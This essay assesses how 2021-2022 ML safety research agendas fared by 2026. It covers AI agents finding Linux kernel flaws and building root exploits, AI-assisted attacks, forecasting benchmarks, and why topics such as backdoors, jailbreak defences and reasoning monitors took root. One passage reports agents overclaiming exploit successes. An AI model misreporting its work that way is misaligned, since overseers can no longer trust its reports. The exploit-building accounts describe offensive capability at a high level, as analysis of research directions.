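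By late 2026 AI systems were working on a much larger scale. In October OpenAI ran a team of agents on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs Android phones and much of the world's cloud computing. Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, describes the steps. Some agents picked out the security-relevant code that an ordinary user can reach, about 7 per cent of more than 40 million lines. Others searched that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Further agents tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724.

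The system then tried to write exploits, or working attacks, for the most promising flaws. It succeeded for 948 distinct flaws and wrote a patch for each. Each exploit gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The whole run cost $1.2 million, about $1,280 per flaw. These flaws are useful mainly to someone who already has some access to a computer, so they don't by themselves let a stranger break in over the internet.

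The agents' reports were not always reliable. In an early run they claimed 200 successful exploits, but 20 of these used an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. OpenAI added an independent check, and its security researchers review every exploit and patch.

A patch protects users only after the software's maintainers accept it and users install it. Microsoft's figures are more informative about acceptance. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) records that Microsoft's AI-assisted project sent 59 reports to the Linux developers, who had merged 38 fixes by November. The project's researchers demonstrated working exploits for eight of the flaws.

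People have become the bottleneck in dealing with the bugs AI finds. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reported in September that Linux maintainers could barely keep up, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes them as "completely overwhelmed". Microsoft fixed a record 1,235 flaws in its own products in November, according to Muncaster's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (2026), although that total does not show how many AI found.

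### Attackers used the tools too

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers combined cheap open models, or access bought from illegal resellers, with automated attack tools originally built to test defences. These tools resemble the pentesters that Woodside and Hendrycks had wanted researchers to avoid.

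None of the weaknesses these attackers exploited was new. An agent can find a forgotten password key or an unprotected connection in minutes, while a person might miss it for years. It also searches more thoroughly than a person and costs little to run. The NCSC said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the tools are still noisy enough to detect easily.

This helps reconcile the rise in attacks with remarks that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made three weeks earlier. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and noted that the Linux project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Defenders had been using AI to find unknown flaws in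 widely used software. Fixing those flaws does not protect organisations that neglect known precautions, for example by leaving a password key in public view, and attackers were using AI to find such organisations.

The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker can accept many failed attempts, while a defender's agent that shuts down the wrong server may do as much damage as an intruder.

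### Was the growth defensive?

The growth mostly failed to meet the condition set in 2021. The DARPA contest came closest because it awarded three times as many points for a patch as for an input that triggers a flaw. But its systems still learned to produce such inputs, which can be the first step of an attack. OpenAI's system builds complete attacks. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers found ten techniques that were new to them and to the outside experts they consulted, and the company has kept the details secret.

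Exploits are useful for defence because, when maintainers have thousands of reports to read, a working attack proves that a flaw is real and shows how urgent it is. A team that strictly obeyed the condition would have sent them only a long list of unproven flaws. Woodside and Hendrycks's distinction suits intrusion detectors, which are of little use to attackers, better than it suits systems that search code for flaws.

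The condition also assumed that researchers could choose whether to help attackers or defenders. Much of the progress came from better language models, and a model that can repair code can usually help to attack it. The DARPA finalists used models from commercial developers, and OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) also attributes the changed risk to the progress of frontier models. Even if every cyber defence researcher had worked only on detectors, attackers would still have had most of these abilities.

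The 2022 tractability rating, the highest of the twelve problems, was therefore right. Woodside and Hendrycks had also predicted that better reasoning and the ability to handle longer texts would help models analyse code. But they rated how easily researchers could improve defences, and even much better defences don't make anyone safer if attacks improve as quickly.

### How to score a forecast

Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, which rewards accuracy as well as calibration. That suits a leader, who wants both. If a forecaster gives event *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, the score over *n* events is

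B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower score is better. If it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who says 30 per cent every day scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. One who says 80 per cent on the wet days and 10 per cent on the dry days scores 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.019. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

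In 2022 Woodside and Hendrycks called forecasting "fairly outside the capabilities of current models" and rated its tractability two out of three. They thought better information retrieval might help. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) described a system that searched for news articles, summarised the relevant ones and averaged several forecasts. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2021 overview paper, was also a co-author of this one. On questions from forecasting websites, the system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of the sites' users (lower is better).

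ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, compares models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. It asks only about events that have not yet happened, so no model can have seen the answers in training. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, which would close the gap in

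(0.101 − 0.081) ÷ 0.016 = 1.25 years

The institute itself projected a date of November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 is now several generations old, so the 2025 gap probably overstates the experts' lead over today's models. The comparison also depends on the adjustment for difficulty, because the people and most of the models answered different questions.

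Forecasting proved more tractable than the rating suggested, but again largely because general models improved. GPT-4.5 was a general-purpose model, not a specialised forecaster. Some had feared that forecasting research would speed up AI, but there is no sign that it did so much, and the effect was mostly that general capability improved forecasts. That left less for a separate research programme to add.

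A good average score may be a poor guide to how well a forecaster predicts the crises discussed in the overview papers. If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 1 per cent has an expected score of 0.0099, and one who says it is impossible has an expected score of 0.0100. That difference is 1/200 of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. Woodside and Hendrycks noted that a benchmark would need decades of historical data to measure how well a system predicts such rare events.

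### Do leaders use them?

Governments used computer forecasts before language models could make them. The European Union, for example, has long used a statistical index of conflict risk in its early-warning work. Hendrycks and colleagues cited a 2021 American military experiment as a sign that some forecasts were starting to incorporate machine learning. These uses show that governments wanted forecasts, but they did not result from the agenda item.

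The clearest public example of a leader consulting a language model is closer to the proposed advisory systems. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often used AI tools such as ChatGPT for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether to consider the opposite. Critics objected that voters had not elected ChatGPT. His remarks show that a leader will use a chatbot to look for things he may have missed, but they don't show that it improved any decision.

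There is little public evidence that governments base major decisions on forecasts from language models, though some use may be secret, particularly in intelligence and defence. Institutions also face obstacles to using even an accurate model. An official who follows a forecast has to justify the decision afterwards, and the model's explanation may not match how it produced the forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warned that leaders might rely too much on such a tool, or take greater risks because they had it.

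## What explains which items spread?

Larger models explain much of the growth in forecasting and cyber defence, but they can't explain why interpretability grew or why machine ethics benchmarks did not. The twelve problems that Hendrycks and Mazeika rated in 2022 allow a rough test of this explanation and several others. The table shows their ratings, from one to three dots, and adds three unrated agenda items.

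| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Outcome | Where the work is now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | Took root | Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection |
| Transparency (interpretability) | 3 | 1 | 1 | Took root | Audits, probes and a large research community |
| Trojans (backdoors) | 3 | 2 | 2 | Took root | Planted flaws that test detectors and auditors |
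| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | Took root | Lie detection and training for honesty |
| ML for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 | Took root | Agents that find and repair software flaws |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 | Absorbed | Safeguard classifiers and monitors of written reasoning |
| Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 | Absorbed | Research on factual errors in language models |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 | Absorbed | Constitutions and character training |
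| Power aversion | 3 | 3 | 2 | Absorbed | General alignment training |
| ML for improving epistemics | 2 | 3 | 2 | Absorbed | General-purpose models that forecast well |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 | Small | Projects that charities and public funders support |
| Value clarification | 3 | 3 | 1 | Small | No well-known benchmark or institution |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | – | – | – | Took root | System cards and government institutes |
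| Preference training | – | – | – | Took root | A standard step in building a chatbot |
| Accounting for capability side effects | – | – | – | Small | A few benchmarks and one funder's rules |

Some of these outcomes are debatable. Power aversion could count as small, because general alignment training only partly covers it. Cyber defence took root, but much of the growth was in tools that can also be used for attacks.

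### The ratings as forecasts

Of the three ratings, tractability best predicted which problems took root. Cyber defence, the only problem with three dots, took root, and both of the small problems had one dot. But interpretability also had one dot and became the largest area. Of the eight problems with two dots, three took root and five were absorbed by other work, so the rating doesn't distinguish between those two outcomes.

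If chance alone had decided which two problems stayed small, both would have come from the three least tractable ones with a probability of

3 ÷ 66 ≈ 4.5 per cent

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on a judgement call about whether power aversion is small. If power aversion counts as small, the chance of finding at least two of the three small problems in the least tractable group is 28 ÷ 220, or about 13 per cent, which is nearly three times as high. Anyone who searches three columns of ratings for a pattern after the event also has several chances to find one.

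The more neglected problems took root less often. Two of the seven problems with three dots for neglectedness took root, compared with three of the five with one or two dots. This is weak evidence, because a split at least that lopsided in favour of the less neglected problems would happen by chance about 31 per cent of the time. The direction is unsurprising, since a crowded field already has supervisors, students and reviewers.

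How neglected a field appears also depends on which work is counted as part of it. A reader of the forum post by Woodside and Hendrycks questioned its neglectedness rating for cooperative AI, noting that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone. Few of those papers can have been about existential risk, but the people who wrote them could have moved to that topic more easily than most researchers.

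Treating the ratings as forecasts of popularity is slightly unfair, since a field can attract many people and still progress slowly. The accompanying comments did include some actual predictions. Woodside and Hendrycks rightly expected automated moral philosophy to remain neglected compared with general research systems, and they were also right about honesty. They also recorded the objection that studying backdoors might be unnecessary because people could read a model's bad intentions in its train of thought. Developers now do something like this, though later experiments found limits to it.

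Their worst miss was on forecasting, a skill they thought had little to do with general intelligence. General-purpose models became good at it anyway.

### Rival explanations

The timing suggests that language models contributed a lot to the growth. *Whose Safety?* found 160 safety papers in 2023, or 1.5 per cent of the papers in its venues, and 580 in 2024, or 4.0 per cent. Conferences accept papers months after researchers begin the work, so projects begun after ChatGPT's release would appear at roughly this time. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* found that language-model topics grew exponentially between 2020 and 2025, and that safety and robustness grew fastest, in both papers and citations.

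Anomaly detection fits this explanation best. It had benchmarks and an active community, but nobody could define what was normal for a model trained on text from across the web. Moral decision-making fits worst. The ETHICS benchmark consisted of text from the start and researchers tested language models on it, yet developers took little interest in it.

Companies and governments also began to want safety research in 2023, so timing alone cannot show whether items spread because of this demand or because of the new models. Demand explains the growth of adversarial robustness particularly well, since developers need safeguards before they can sell some of their models. It also explains why cooperative AI stayed small, because no single company is responsible for how well its agents cooperate with a rival's. Demand explains interpretability less well, because the field grew rapidly before developers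 had much use for the results.

Low cost helps explain why interpretability spread, because a student can do the research on a small open model. But machine ethics benchmarks were at least as cheap to run and did not take root. Cyber defence fits this explanation worst, because it took root even though serious work, such as OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel, can be very expensive.

Hendrycks and Mazeika expected benchmarks to draw researchers to a problem. Adversarial robustness best supports this view. The jailbreak benchmark HarmBench came partly from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs. According to CAIS's *Center for AI Safety 2024 Year in Review* (2024), the American and British safety institutes relied on HarmBench when testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Benchmarks may help a field grow, but they are evidently neither necessary nor sufficient.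 Machine ethics did not spread despite having several benchmarks, and interpretability spread even though its critics complained in 2022 that it had no metrics.

Machine ethics may also have been held back because it needs people from both AI safety and AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined co-authorship and found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stay within one field or the other. Much of AI ethics, though, concerns how systems treat people, for example whether they discriminate, and few of its researchers try to build models that reason about morality.

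The last explanation is that some items stayed small because larger models solved the problem without dedicated research. This explains forecasting well but power aversion poorly. Woodside and Hendrycks expected more capable models to have stronger reasons to seek power, so waiting for scale to fix the problem made little sense, yet few people made power aversion its own research field.

Demand and ease of entry together account for more of the table than any other pair of explanations, but twelve cases provide only modest support. Six explanations that each either apply or don't can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations never occur among the twelve problems, and several different accounts could fit. The cases also aren't independent, because one small group chose and defined all twelve, and ChatGPT affected all of them at once. Nobody can observe what would have happened to anomaly detection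 if image classifiers had remained the centre of the field.

### Where the grants went

Funding only partly explains which items spread. The dataset behind the keyword counts also lists 79 grants for AI safety, worth $763.6 million in total, of which about $96.7 million went to evaluations and about $1.04 million to interpretability. On these figures, money could explain why evaluations spread, but not why interpretability did. It also doesn't explain why cooperative AI spread less than interpretability, since the $15 million commitment behind the Cooperative AI Foundation was about 14 times the recorded grants for interpretability.

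A simple division shows that the interpretability figure must be missing nearly all the money. The same dataset counts 1,189 interpretability preprints from 2021 to 2025, so if those grants had paid for everything, each paper would have cost

$1,040,000 ÷ 1,189 ≈ $875

That might pay a researcher for a week. The dataset's largest omission is what companies spend on their own staff and computers, which matters a great deal for interpretability because Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have teams working on it. The dataset also leaves out university salaries. It puts training programmes and fellowships, through which many people enter interpretability, in a separate field-building category, which received $326.1 million. It also records investment separately from grants. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $50 million from investors, nearly 50 times the grant total for interpretability.

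The evaluations figure has different problems. About $76 million of it comes from government bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union. Part of that is announced budget rather than money spent, such as Canada's C$50 million over five years, and these bodies do more than run tests. But the dataset counts roughly $159 million for Britain's AISI and its associated programmes as field-building, although testing models is one of AISI's main jobs.

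The dataset has no grants for evaluations before 2024, and nearly all the money was granted in 2024 and 2025. By then developers had built evaluations into their policies, and Britain had opened its institute. Grants therefore cannot have started the growth of evaluations, though they probably helped it continue.

Public money may now be reaching interpretability too. Granted AI, a grant-search company, reported that DARPA, NSF and AISI's American counterpart planned to launch a joint forum for university research in summer 2026. The forum would make awards of $750,000 to $3 million, and its subjects would include interpretability and adversarial robustness.

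### Who writes the papers

The makers of the conference classification searched the full texts of about 2,300 safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. About 600 had such a link. The share with a link fell from 56 per cent in 2019 (5 of 9) to 16 per cent in 2026 (150 of 954). The number of papers with a link increased 30-fold over that period, while the number without one rose from 4 to 804. The search missed an estimated 10 per cent of affiliations, which is far too few to change this trend.

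The mentoring programme MATS led the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Mila's count is probably too high because the counting rule for non-companies was loose. Companies more often contribute to papers that other people lead. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51.

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the philanthropic funder that authors thanked most often. They thanked it in 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund, which came second, but those 120 are only about 5 per cent of the total.

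Most of the growth came from people with no visible tie to the safety organisations. The overview papers could still have contributed to it, because Hendrycks wrote the 2021 paper to recruit thousands of researchers from outside those organisations. But the same growth would have occurred if none of these people had read the paper and ChatGPT had simply made language models the obvious thing to study.

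### Did the overview papers cause any of this?

The most direct sign of an overview paper's influence is on CAIS's *Compute Cluster* page, which offered safety researchers free use of 256 powerful processors and referred them to "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" for suitable topics. The resulting papers include four on subjects from that agenda: an automated method for jailbreaking GPT-4, the MACHIAVELLI games, a lie detector that asks a model unrelated follow-up questions, and a dataset of insecure computer code.

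By the end of 2024, the CAIS cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them in 2024. The keyword search found 2,191 safety preprints that year, so the cluster's share was at most about 3.5 per cent. Some of the researchers would presumably have found computing power elsewhere without the cluster. CAIS has since limited new outside applications to people with safety grants from Schmidt Sciences.

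CAIS also ran a course on machine-learning safety and a benchmark competition called SafeBench, for which 120 researchers registered. CAIS's *Field Building* page lists three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The competition's four categories were robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications, nearly the same as the four areas of the 2021 paper. Hendrycks clearly provided money, teaching and equipment for the subjects on his list. The effect of the paper itself is less clear, since he might have supported the same subjects without writing it.

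The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems is a more interesting case because an agency outside this circle ran it. NSF published the call in February 2023, offering $20 million over two years, of which Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. The negotiations had taken a year, so they began well before ChatGPT was released and cannot have been a response to it.

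NSF's description of the programme cites none of the overview papers, but much of it resembles them. NSF asks for robustness to extreme events, monitoring for anomalies and "unknown unknowns", and ways of reverse-engineering a model to find unexpected behaviour. It lists unjustified confidence and "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures to prevent, which closely matches the 2021 paper's discussion of calibration and competent errors. Its rule on safety gains that arise as by-products also resembles the 2022 argument about capabilities externalities.

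The NSF programme also differed from the 2021 agenda. It excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which was a large part of that agenda, and required rigorous evidence that a whole system met a precise safety specification. The resemblance makes some influence likely, perhaps through people who knew both the papers and the funders, but does not prove it. The effect was also limited. Cooper (2024) reported that 11 projects would share $10.9 million, about $1 million each. Although monitoring for anomalies was one of the programme's central aims, anomaly detection did not become a main branch of language-model safety.

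There is clearer evidence that Critch and Krueger's paper influenced a funder, because the $10 million multi-agent fund of 2026 lists it among the earlier work behind the call, six years after the paper was published. Citations in research papers would be weaker evidence of influence, since researchers often cite an overview to introduce a problem they have already chosen.

The first argument against a large effect is that the field was already growing. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found that the number of safety publications per year had been growing at an increasing rate since 2016, four years before the first overview paper. It attributed this partly to the spread of deep learning.

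The pattern of growth is stronger evidence against the view that the overview papers strongly steered the field. If they had, one would expect more work on the problems they called neglected. Hendrycks and his colleagues put much of their own effort into machine ethics, limits on power and the accounting of side effects, but none of these took root under its own name. Interpretability and adversarial robustness did, although the same researchers had called them crowded. Honesty is the best counterexample, but Woodside and Hendrycks had predicted that it would be easy to sell.

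Hendrycks and Mazeika had also hoped to influence decisions in a crisis. They quoted the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Their example of such an idea was anomaly detection. The alarm that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4 came closest to such a crisis, but governments and companies turned to dangerous-capability tests instead of anomaly detection. The 2021 paper had asked for those tests too, but developers deciding whether to release a powerful model clearly needed them anyway.

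In its 2024 review, CAIS concluded from the safetywashing study that much existing "safety" work did not measure or improve anything distinct from general capabilities.
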